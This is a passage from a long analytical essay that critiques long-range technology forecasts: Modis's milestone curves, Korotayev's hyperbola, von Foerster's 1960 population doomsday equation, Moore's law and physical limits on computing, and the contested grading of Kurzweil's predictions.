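Modis calculated these scores from the milestones' dates alone. He assumed that all milestones were equally important and inferred rapid change from a short wait for the next one. He did not measure how the steam engine or the transistor affected people's lives. If the Internet mattered only a tenth as much as writing, its score should be a tenth of what the formula gives.

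### Where the dates came from

Modis has acknowledged the data's weaknesses. Boyer sent his milestones without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other lists heavily influenced both. One list came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates, and the rest concentrated on their authors' specialities. The sources also disagreed about when individual events happened, dating the Big Bang anywhere from 13 to 20 billion years ago.

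Kurzweil added one more list, from the second of the two articles, and claimed 15 independent sources. According to Modis, the extra list was the average of 13 of the others. An average agrees well with the numbers that went into it, so including it made the evidence look more consistent without adding new data.

The most serious weakness is in the twentieth-century data. Modis included his own list partly because the other authors had neglected that period. His appendix shows that no other list includes the dates for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (1950) or for the Internet (1995), which matter most for forecasting what comes next.

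### Opposite forecasts from the same list

Modis fitted two curves to the scores, using each milestone's position in the list in place of the calendar year. On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is about 47 percent as long as the one before. The other curve, the growth rate of an S-curve, looks exponential at first, then peaks and declines, so the gaps shorten and then lengthen again. The best fit put the peak around 1990.

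Modis later gave the forecasts as calendar years:

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential soon becomes absurd because the gaps between milestones shrink so fast that an endless series of them would fit into about 25 years. Modis took this as a common-sense argument for the S-curve. The dates in the exponential column are his extrapolation, not Kurzweil's.

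The S-curve also fitted better. Modis reported a chi-square of 20.2 with 24 degrees of freedom for the S-curve, and 28.3 with 25 for the exponential. Both are close to 1 per degree of freedom, so either curve is compatible with the data. If the error estimates were sound, a drop of 8 for one extra constant would still be good evidence for the S-curve, because chance would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time. But Modis normally estimated the error from the spread between sources, and he was the only source for 1950 and 1995, so he "arbitrarily" used the average error for those dates.

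The published constants make it possible to work out what each curve implies for the most recent gaps.

| Gap | Modis's dates | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 123 years | 129 | 108 |
| Modern physics to DNA and nuclear energy | 50 years | 61 | 62 |
| DNA and nuclear energy to the Internet | 45 years | 29 | 42 |

The exponential does slightly better on the first gap, and the two curves miss the second by the same amount. The S-curve does much better only on the third, and Modis alone chose the dates at both ends of that gap. If he had also counted the personal computer, around 1980, the 45 years would have split into gaps of 30 and 15 years, close to the 29 and 13 that the exponential gives for two successive gaps. He later called the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments" for the S-curve.

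Modis also tried the method on thirteen transitions in evolution chosen by Richard Coren. The S-curve fitted them very well, but it peaked around 1860, some 130 years earlier than before. He called this "exceptionally good agreement", though he added that it must be partly luck. A difference of 130 years is tiny over 15 billion years, but it is far too large for a method used to choose between 2009 and 2033.

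A forecaster who is sure that the curve is an S-curve still has to locate its peak. In his 2006 review of Kurzweil's book, Modis made a second estimate, starting from Kurzweil's claim that the world had reached the "knee" of the exponential. The resulting S-curve peaks at the fourth milestone after the Internet, around 2020, when a new milestone would be arriving every six months. Modis considered this in good agreement with his earlier result, given how crude the methods were, even though the earlier result implied a wait of decades for a milestone.

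### No milestone, then AI

In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone that the exponential had placed in 2009. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which first appeared in a journal in 2022, reported that there had still been no new milestone, although there should have been five by then according to the exponential. He took this as support for the S-curve and kept its dates. He suggested that by 2033 a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, could count as the next milestone. For 2078 he proposed teleportation or the creation of life. Boyer had sent two gloomier future milestones with his original list, in which people first devastate the environment and then disappear.

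In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023. He rebuilt the data for this paper, keeping only human history from the domestication of fire onwards. He reused Sagan's and Boyer's lists and one that he had made with a colleague, and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. Four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions. This gave him 128 events, which he reduced to 14 milestones.

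Some early dates changed a great deal. In the old list, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people mastered fire 325,000 years ago. In the new list, the mastery of fire comes more than 400,000 years before *Homo sapiens*. These changes hardly affect the forecast, because the fit depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance.

AI arrived 28 years after the Internet. The exponential had implied a gap of 14 years and the S-curve one of 38, so the exponential was off by 14 years and the S-curve by 10. The S-curve was only slightly closer, since a milestone dated two years earlier, in 2021, would have been equally far from both. The comparison also depends on the starting point. In 2002 Modis had counted both forecasts from 2000, which gave about 2013 for the exponential and 2038 for the S-curve, and on those dates the exponential was closer. He later counted from the Internet's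 date of 1995, as his formula requires.

The choice of 2023 is debatable too. Modis dates a milestone to the time when society begins to feel its impact significantly, and his entry for 2023 covers "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". But Facebook had passed a billion users by 2012. If he had dated the milestone by social media, the exponential would have done better. Modis set no rule in advance for what would count as the next milestone or how to date it, so the test's outcome depended on his judgement after the event.

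If his dates are right, they are evidence against the slowdown he had forecast. The 2002 curve implied that no gap would ever be shorter than about 38 years and that the gaps would soon lengthen. Going by the most prominent events in the new list, the gap before the Internet was 46 years and the next was 28, so milestones became more frequent. The increase was smaller than the exponential requires, because the second gap was 61 percent as long as the first instead of 47 percent. Acceleration at a decreasing rate would fit these dates better than either original forecast.

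Modis fitted the S-curve again. The minimum gap fell to about 26 years, and the peak moved from just before the Internet to three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or roughly 2016. He considered the new results largely compatible with the old ones because the curve had the same width. But the papers were published 23 years apart and the peak moved about 26 years later, and both fits placed it close to the time of publication. The new fit puts the next milestone in 2050 or 2052, and the one after it between 2085 and 2092.

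The two years given for the next milestone come from grouping the same events in two ways, so the difference between them is not a margin of error. Modis estimated errors from the spread of dates within each cluster, and wrote that he made no attempt to estimate systematic errors. These would include choosing the wrong milestones, using milestones of unequal importance or fitting the wrong type of curve. His previous forecast missed by ten years, which is a better guide to the uncertainty than the difference between the two forecast years.

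He reported an R² of 0.98 as evidence of a good fit, although he had once criticised Kurzweil for relying on that measure. He also checked that the fitted values were neither consistently too high nor too low, which addresses his own example of the steep and flat lines. However, nine of the thirteen scores in the fit are less than a tenth of the largest, so the high R² depends mostly on the last four. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass close to four points and still predict the next one poorly.

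Modis (2026) is more cautious in the latest version, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He calls the milestones a "heuristic indicator" and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. He still expects the next cluster around 2050, probably made up of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. Those fields will almost certainly produce important advances around then, so the forecast needs a rule for deciding whether they amount to a milestone.

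### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term historical trends at HSE University in Moscow, found another curve in the same 28 milestones. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, followed a method that the physicist Alexander Panov had used in 2003. Panov took the number of milestones per year, which is 1 divided by the gap in years, and plotted it against the calendar date. For Modis's list, the best fit was

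y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the year. The rate rises tenfold whenever the time left until 2029 falls to a tenth. It comes to about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829, and would become infinite in 2029.

While Modis was working in Geneva, Panov compiled his own list in Moscow that begins with the origin of life. They used different sources and did not know of each other's work. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2023) gives almost the same formula for Panov's list, 1.886 / (2027 − t).

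*The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) reports that a hyperbola fits the milestone data with an R² of 0.999, compared with only 0.28 for an exponential. Korotayev criticised Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential and failing to notice that his own chart had a mathematical singularity. This criticism would not have troubled Kurzweil much, since he had explained in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that he used "singularity" as a metaphor for the horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside, rather than for a point of infinity.

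Korotayev's hyperbola is nearly the same curve as Modis's exponential, so the two results do not contradict each other either. The exponential that fit poorly in Korotayev's analysis grows by a fixed percentage per year, while Modis's grows by a fixed percentage per milestone. If each gap between milestones is 47 percent as long as the last, the current gap and all later ones add up to 1/(1 − 0.47), or 1.89, times the current gap. The rate of milestones is therefore 1.89 divided by the time left until the gaps shrink to zero, which is a hyperbola with almost the same constant as Korotayev's. Korotayev's formula has also failed in much the same way as Modis's. From 1995, it implies further milestones around 2012, 2020 and 2024, but Modis found only one, in 2023.

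An R² of 0.999 is also much weaker support for the year 2029 than it seems. The chart covers more than ten billion years on logarithmic scales, so moving the singularity by a few decades affects only the last few points. Repeating the calculation with a singularity in 2005 or 2060 still gives an R² that rounds to 0.999. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, also listed a "Panov–Diakonov" singularity in 2004.

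Korotayev interprets 2029 as an inflection point, after which technological change will slow down in the long run, rather than as the date of an explosion of technology. He thinks the slowdown has already begun. He argues by analogy with world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbola that fitted past population closely and became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth began to fall below that curve in the early 1970s, and the date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive.

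The example shows that a hyperbola can fit centuries of data and then stop fitting within a few years. It does not show that technology is slowing down, since families can have fewer children while inventors work faster. Modis links population to technology more directly, arguing that more people produce more innovation. He points out that population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity, and that people take about that long to grow up and start contributing. He admits that this is not proof. He noticed the delay after drawing both curves, so the match is only a suggestion for others to test.

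### Whether recent events only seem more important

Panov and Modis worked separately, but both made their lists around the year 2000, so the lists may share a bias toward recent events, which people know more about and remember better. Modis raised this objection himself in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook had been. He accepted that fading memory alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern", without any real acceleration. He later recalled that the book's editor had vehemently opposed including the passage.

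Suppose, for example, that great events have always occurred at a steady rate, but an author names only three for each tenfold increase in age. The author might choose events from 10, 22, 46, 100, 215, 464 and 1,000 years ago. From oldest to most recent, the gaps are 536, 249, 115, 54, 25 and 12 years. The rate of milestones then appears to be 1.87 divided by the number of years before the list was written. This is a hyperbola with a constant very close to Panov's and Korotayev's, and its singularity falls in the year the author made the list. Modis's 28 milestones come to about three for every tenfold increase in age. He also used bins that widen with age and chose them to hold one cluster each, which favours this kind of spacing.

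Modis replied to the objection in 2025, arguing that people are unlikely to forget events of the highest importance, even over 700,000 years. His forecasts also depend mainly on the milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything comparable. He did not think any recent milestone had gone unnoticed either, because people recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once, and of nuclear energy in advance.

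These are reasonable answers to the worry about forgetting, but they don't address the possibility that people overrate recent events. Historians remember the telegraph, the railway and vaccination, but Modis's list has no separate milestone for any of them, while the Internet and AI each have one. A list written in 1900 might well have given the telegraph its own entry. If people in 2500 group the transistor, the Internet and AI as one computer revolution, two of the most recent gaps will disappear, along with most of the evidence for where the curve is heading.

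Historians could test whether great inventions and discoveries have become more frequent by collecting lists of the greatest ones written around 1800, 1900 and 2000, and counting how many entries in each list date from the fifty years before it was written. The later lists should have more of these recent entries if great events have become more frequent, but the three counts should be about the same if the crowding of entries near the present comes only from the authors' point of view.

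## Whether a fitted growth curve is a law of nature

Modis preferred the S-curve for his milestones partly because it fitted better and partly because he regards logistic growth as a natural law and exponential growth as merely its early stage. A law would be a much better basis for a forecast than a trend, because a trend, as Popper argued, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

### The rule behind the S-curve

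The logistic curve follows from the rule that growth is proportional both to what already exists and to what remains. If X is the amount so far, M is the ceiling and α is the growth rate at the start, the rule is

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

The easiest way to solve this is to look at y = M/X − 1, the ratio of the growth that remains to the growth already achieved. Under the rule, y shrinks by the same percentage in every period, so y = e^(−α(t − t₀)), where t₀ is the time when half the growth is complete. Rearranging gives the S-curve:

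X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Anything that obeys the rule must follow this curve, but whether a particular technology obeys it is a question of fact. We have a clear reason to expect rabbits in a fenced field to obey it, because the grass can feed only so many. An epidemic in a town can infect only the people who live there. In cases like these, someone can estimate the ceiling without looking at the curve, but nobody can count the useful inventions that people have yet to make.

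Modis has had some success in predicting a ceiling from the curve alone. He fitted an S-curve to the share of American deaths caused by AIDS, using data up to 1988, and it levelled off at 2.3 percent, far below what many people feared. The actual share followed his curve until about 1995, after which better treatment brought it down. The method did badly for the Internet. In 2012 he wrote that use had already reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and should not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. About nine in ten people now use it in both places.

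Modis's account of energy raises a more basic problem. In 1988 he charted each fuel's share of world consumption as a series of S-curves, with coal declining and natural gas replacing oil. Twenty years later coal had held its share at the expense of gas. Modis described the gap between coal use and "coal's naturally declining trajectory" as a source of pressure on the system, which environmentalists would probably express, rather than as an error in the curves. But if every departure from a curve counts as pressure to return to it, no data can count against it.

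### Estimating a ceiling from early data

An S-curve looks exponential at first because y is then so large that adding 1 to it makes little difference. Leaving out the 1 gives the matching exponential, M/y, while the S-curve itself is M/(1 + y). The exponential is therefore higher by a fraction 1/y. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, y equals (1 − p)/p, so the gap is

p / (1 − p)

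At 13 percent of the ceiling this comes to 0.13/0.87, or 15 percent.

Suppose a forecaster's measurements have errors of about 15 percent and still look exponential. The quantity has probably not passed 13 percent of its ceiling, which means the ceiling is at least 7.7 times the present level. The data would look much the same if the ceiling were a hundred or a million times the present level, so they put no upper limit on it.

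Even the minimum is approximate. A long series of measurements can reveal a gap between an S-curve and an exponential that is smaller than the error in any one measurement. But a forecaster who doesn't know the original growth rate may fit a slightly slower exponential and miss a larger gap. For example, Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative US oil extraction about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when the total had reached roughly 20 percent of his estimated ceiling.

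That ceiling can change because the amount of oil people can profitably extract depends on technology and prices, even though the amount in the ground is finite. Modis called the S-curve's fit to the oil data excellent. The curve implied that annual production, which had peaked in 1970, would keep falling towards zero. But hydraulic fracturing then made it profitable to extract oil from shale, and annual production more than doubled between 2008 and 2023.

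A fitted ceiling can also depend heavily on which years the forecaster includes. Modis estimated from twentieth-century data that world population would level off at 9 billion. When he used data going back to the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. He put the uncertainty of the second estimate at up to 75 percent, but even its lower end is almost fifty times the first. He suggested that both estimates might be right if further S-curves of population growth follow the present one. In that case, 9 billion would be a temporary ceiling, and a forecaster could not have found the larger one from the twentieth-century curve.

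### From the knee to the ceiling

Modis tried to find a maximum from Kurzweil's claim that many technologies are now at the "knee" of their exponential curves. The position of a knee depends on the scale of the graph, but he reasoned that if people tend to see it at about the same fraction of the eventual maximum, that fraction would show how much growth remained. He looked for this fraction in three cases in 2006 and returned to them in 2012.

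| Growth process | Knee in 2006, as share of ceiling | Knee in 2012, as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28% or 8% | 8% |
| Total US oil production | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors on a chip | 3% | About 12% |

In 2006 he thought the population explosion had begun around 1950, when population was at 28 percent of its ceiling, but he noted that some historians dated it to the seventeenth century, when population was at 8 percent. In 2012 he gave only the 8 percent figure. For oil, he moved the knee to the early 1930s, by which time cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport.

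For transistors, he instead took the present as the knee, since Kurzweil had said the knee was near, and calculated the ceiling from Gordon Moore's opinion of how many more times the number of transistors would double. Five more doublings would multiply the number by 32, so the present number was 3 percent of the ceiling. By 2012 Moore expected only three more doublings, which would multiply the number by 8 and make the present number 12.5 percent of the ceiling.

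In the 2006 figures, the ceiling ranges from 4 to 33 times the level at the knee, and in the 2012 figures from 8 to 14 times. Most of this apparent gain in precision came from new choices about where to put the knee. Three examples are also too few to establish a general rule, and Modis estimated all three ceilings himself.

Modis's ceiling for transistors has turned out to be far too low. His latest data point was Intel's Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors in 2012, and his ceiling was eight times that, or about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip released in 2023, has 92 billion. The comparison is not exact because the M3 Max includes a graphics processor, but its count is much closer to the 140 billion that doubling every two years would have produced than to Modis's ceiling.

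### S-curves that replace one another

Kurzweil argues that any such ceiling applies to one method of computing, and that another method will take over. Modis replied that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too. He noted that chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and that Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the whole series slowed to a stop.

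Modis also worked out how to estimate how far a series of products has progressed along its large S-curve. In his model, the small S-curves within the large one last longest in the middle and then get shorter. If new products appear three times as often as they did at the slowest stage, the large curve is about 87 percent complete. A worker loading boxes of computers onto trucks could therefore judge how close the technology was to exhaustion by how often the names on the boxes changed.

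Modis applied this method to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP lasted longest before its successor appeared. Vista lasted 57 percent as long as XP, and Windows 7 would last 53 percent as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012, as it did. Modis concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 percent of the way to its ceiling and would reach it by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, about a year longer than XP. By Modis's method, that would put Windows back near the middle of its growth. More likely, Microsoft had started to deliver large updates without changing the product's name, so the time between names no longer measured the pace of development.

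Modis is right that a series of S-curves need not continue forever. His two examples are persuasive because there are independent reasons for the series to end. Every element heavier than lead is radioactive, so chemists were bound to run out of stable ones, and Italy has a limited amount of land that needs a railway. A forecaster needs a similar reason to expect methods of computing to run out. Modis expected a new series of S-curves in computing to begin around 2030, so he did not regard even the larger curve as final. He and Kurzweil agree that growth must stop somewhere, but no one can determine the ceiling from the data while the curve is still rising.

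### An equation that reached infinity in 2026

The equation that predicted an infinite human population in November 2026 also came from a simple rule of growth. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published it in 1960 with his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They accepted that in most species a growing population increases competition, which slows growth per head, as in a logistic curve. But because people can communicate and cooperate, they suggested that a larger human population might protect itself better from nature, so growth per head would rise.

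In the simplest version, growth per head is proportional to the number of people, N:

dN/dt = aN²

This means that 1/N falls by the same amount every year. It must therefore reach zero at a definite date, when N becomes infinite. The researchers allowed the exponent to vary slightly and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

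where t is the year. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was 7 percent. The formula also gives the yearly growth rate, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Population by formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth by formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
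| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% | 1.0% |

For more than thirty years the formula looked accurate or even too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern says in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that it began to fall behind around 1993.

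The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rates. Growth per head was supposed to rise with population, but it peaked in the 1960s and then fell, so the rule had stopped working about twenty years before the population dropped below the curve. The total took longer to fall below the curve because earlier growth had outpaced the formula. It is therefore better to test a growth rule directly, against growth rates, than to check only the total.

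Biology also prevented the rule from holding to the end. Under the formula, the population doubles in about half the time left before it becomes infinite, so during the last eighteen months it would have had to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), demographers pointed out this kind of flaw soon after the formula appeared. One of them, Harold Dorn, predicted that it would set a record for how quickly a forecast proved unreliable. He was right to distrust the formula, but its forecasts were fairly accurate for three decades.

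The researchers gave the date an error of plus or minus 5.5 years. They based this on the scatter of the population estimates around the curve, assuming that the curve itself was right. Moving the date to 2032, the late end of the range, would still give about 15 billion people in 2020, nearly twice the real number. A good fit was also not enough to determine the date. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online article with an interactive version of the model, shows that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent.

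Von Foerster chose the exact day for effect. The New York Times reported in 1960 that he had picked a convenient Friday the thirteenth near the middle of the range. The population scientist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and calls the date a joke.

Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that he was using the equation to make a point. He and his colleagues described what would happen if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, then discussed how to prevent it. They proposed cutting the average family to just over two children, roughly halving the birth rate. Family size has since fallen to about that level. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, puts the average at about five children per woman in 1960 and 2.2 now,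 and says that population will probably peak at 10.3 billion late this century.

Writers who looked back at the forecast in 2026 disagreed about its purpose. In the journal *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall treated its failure as a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, who wanted to persuade people to act and to show that a fixed model is hopeless for a society that can regulate itself. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children is a fair criticism of the equation, but the paper itself recommended that people make that choice.

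Rocha's account of the motive is convincing, but the researchers did mean one forecast seriously. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would continue to feed the growing population for at least three more generations. That forecast has held up well so far, although hundreds of millions of people still go hungry.

The equation failed because richer people began to have fewer children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this also cancelled a singularity in technology by breaking the loop between population and invention. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers without more births. That is possible, but the mechanism would be new, so we cannot estimate its strength from two thousand years of population data.

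### Moore's law as a target

People can also keep a growth curve going on purpose, as chipmakers did with Moore's law. In the 1990s they started publishing joint roadmaps of the improvements each new generation of chips would need. Shared targets are useful because designing a chip, building the machines to make it and writing software for it all take years. If everyone expects the same improvement by the same date, each company can start work before the others have finished. A company that falls behind may lose its customers.

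The regularity is therefore real and has a known cause, but not the kind of cause a physical law has. Chipmakers could change the rate when the old one became too difficult, and it slowed from doubling every year to doubling every two years. Over thirty years, the first rate multiplies the number of transistors by about a billion and the second by about 33,000. Moore's estimate of when the trend would end also shifted. According to Modis, in 1995 he expected five more generations of chips, and some fifteen years later he still expected three.

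Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, makes a similar argument about AI forecasts. He says scenarios drawn from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives describe what companies already plan to build and can afford to attempt. He calls these scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". He also argues that exponential progress requires exponential spending.

Moore's law did depend on spending, but a plan can also be a forecast. A railway timetable is a plan, and it predicts tomorrow's trains well because the company already has the track, trains and staff, though it would be a poor guide to the trains of 2060. Moore's law was similarly reliable for the next generation or two of chips, because companies had already begun to pay for the factories and machines to make them. Beyond that, it depended on whether another generation would earn back its cost. Sarma and colleagues also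 attribute trends in computing power to the economics of hardware. To judge whether such a trend will last another decade, a forecaster should therefore consider the price of the next factories and the sales expected to pay for them, as well as the past data.

### What physics allows

Physics can show what technology could achieve without predicting when anyone will achieve it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls one such method "exploratory engineering." The engineer designs a machine that nobody can yet build, relying only on well-tested physics and leaving wide margins for anything uncertain. If the analysis is sound, future technology could do at least as much as the machine in the design.

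In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could leave the Earth. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years later. Tsiolkovsky had the physics right, but he could not have used his equations to predict whether spaceflight would take twenty years or two hundred, because that depended on money, war and a great deal of engineering.

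Drexler's best-known designs are in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He calculated that one of them, a computer with sliding molecular rods in place of transistors, could carry out about 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Thirty years later nobody had built it. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the tools for assembling such machines from individual molecules could never work, and Drexler replied that Smalley had attacked a method he had not proposed. Such a design can show that a finished machine would obey the laws of physics without showing whether there is a practical way to make it.

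Other calculations set an upper limit on computing speed. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used quantum mechanics to calculate that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Converting one kilogram of matter entirely into energy, in conditions resembling a nuclear explosion, gives about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

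This limit is close to the 10⁵⁰ operations per second that Modis criticised as Kurzweil's forecast of ultimate computing power. Modis argued that the true ceiling would be below 10²⁵. He extended one of Kurzweil's charts to 2045, which gave 6 × 10²³ for a supercomputer, and then applied his rule that growth after the knee is less than a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase would allow up to 6 × 10²⁵, which is above his ceiling. His estimate also depends on the same unreliable step from knee to ceiling, and on an exponential trend that he doubted would last until 2045.

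Lloyd's figure is a limit on what a kilogram of matter could do under any technology, while Modis's is a guess about what people will build. Another physical limit helps show how far apart the two are. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. If each operation erased a single bit, 10⁵⁰ operations per second would release about 750 times the Sun's power output. A computer could come near Lloyd's limit only by avoiding almost all erasure, which is possible in theory but extremely difficult.

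At 10²⁵ operations per second, the same calculation gives about 30 kilowatts, less than the power of a small car engine. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the minimum would be 30 megawatts, which an ordinary power station could easily supply. Present chips are far less efficient than this, but physics allows far more than 10²⁵ operations per second.

A ceiling at Modis's level would therefore have to come from cost or lack of demand. In 2012 Modis expected demand to disappear, but there is little sign of that so far. Recht puts the resources going to AI companies in the trillions of dollars, and much of that money pays for computing power.

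## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

The target dates of many technology forecasts from the 1990s have now passed. How successful the forecasts look depends heavily on who grades them. Published success rates for Kurzweil's forecasts alone range from 7 to 94 percent.

### Kurzweil's grades for himself

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 in detail. In January 2010 a blogger listed seven of its predictions that seemed to have failed. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions and that 102 of them (94 percent) were right or would be within a few years. By October he was counting 147 predictions in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 115 of them as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, which puts 86 percent in the first two groups.

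Kurzweil mostly uses "essentially correct" for forecasts that came true late. He illustrated this with his bet against Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If none passes until 2033, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own vision will still have been essentially correct, because his critics expect such things to take centuries or never happen. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it is less persuasive for forecasts made ten years ahead, where three years is a large error.

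People can also describe the same miss very differently. Kurzweil had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest one ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM planned to start up a machine that would reach it in 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil considered it off by a few years. Both descriptions fit, because a quantity that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years.

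Kurzweil claimed most of his successes without extending the deadline, but many of them depended on a generous reading. He marked as correct a prediction that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, although he noted in the same entry that most American carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls. He also marked as correct a prediction that young children would routinely read with software that speaks printed text aloud. His evidence was that such software existed, including a product from a company he had founded. He counted the computers inside printers and headsets to get close to a dozen on and around a typical person.

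Kurzweil gave one claim two different grades. The book predicted in two places that people would create most text by speaking. He graded this as partially correct in his section on computers and as wrong in his section on education. He gave the higher grade to the stronger version, which also predicted that the software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists.

### Grades from volunteers

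Kurzweil complained, with some justification, that critics picked out his failures and ignored the rest. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, avoided this by drawing ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 at random. He judged five true to some extent and four false, and could not classify the other. If 86 percent of the predictions had been true by his standard, the chance of finding five or fewer true ones among the nine would have been only about 2 percent.

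Armstrong then asked for volunteers on the forum LessWrong and in a Reddit group about the future. He described the procedure in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. Nine people made 531 assessments, choosing between true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Armstrong allowed two extra years for the predictions to come true, to the end of 2011. He told the volunteers not to mark Kurzweil down for obvious predictions, but to give him no benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. A prediction counted only if someone who read it in 1999 could have understood it well enough to profit from it.

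In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, Armstrong (2013) reported that volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true in 42 percent of their assessments and false or weakly false in 46 percent. One volunteer rated all 172 predictions and so supplied almost a third of the assessments, but the totals hardly changed when Armstrong gave each volunteer equal weight.

A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly, rating 30 percent of statements true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. These volunteers chose which statements to grade. Their instructions also left out the rule to ignore errors in neighbouring statements, so they may have marked some true statements as false because the next sentence was wrong.

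### One paragraph graded both ways

Kurzweil's paragraph about students shows where much of the disagreement comes from. He predicted that students of all ages would typically own a thin, tablet-like computer that weighed less than a pound and had a very sharp display. They would use it mainly by voice and with a pencil-like pointer, create most text by speaking, and get their learning materials wirelessly.

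Kurzweil graded this paragraph as four predictions. He called the first essentially correct, the second partially correct, the third wrong and the fourth correct, which added two successes to his total. Armstrong, who had drawn the paragraph in his random sample, graded it as a single prediction and called it weakly false.

To support the first claim, Kurzweil cited a survey in which 97 percent of college undergraduates owned a computer. He added that smartphones weighed less than a pound and that the new iPad had a high-resolution display for reading. Students could therefore find each feature, but on different devices. Armstrong looked for one device with all the features that students typically owned. The smartphone came closest, and by his account no more than half of teenagers had one in 2011.

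Kurzweil found 86 percent of his predictions correct, while the volunteers found only 42 percent correct. The main difference is how strictly each side read words such as "typically" and "routinely". The way Kurzweil divided up his book cannot explain the gap, because the volunteers graded even smaller pieces. Lateness doesn't explain it either, because the volunteers allowed two extra years, and Kurzweil would still have scored 78 percent without his "essentially correct" group.

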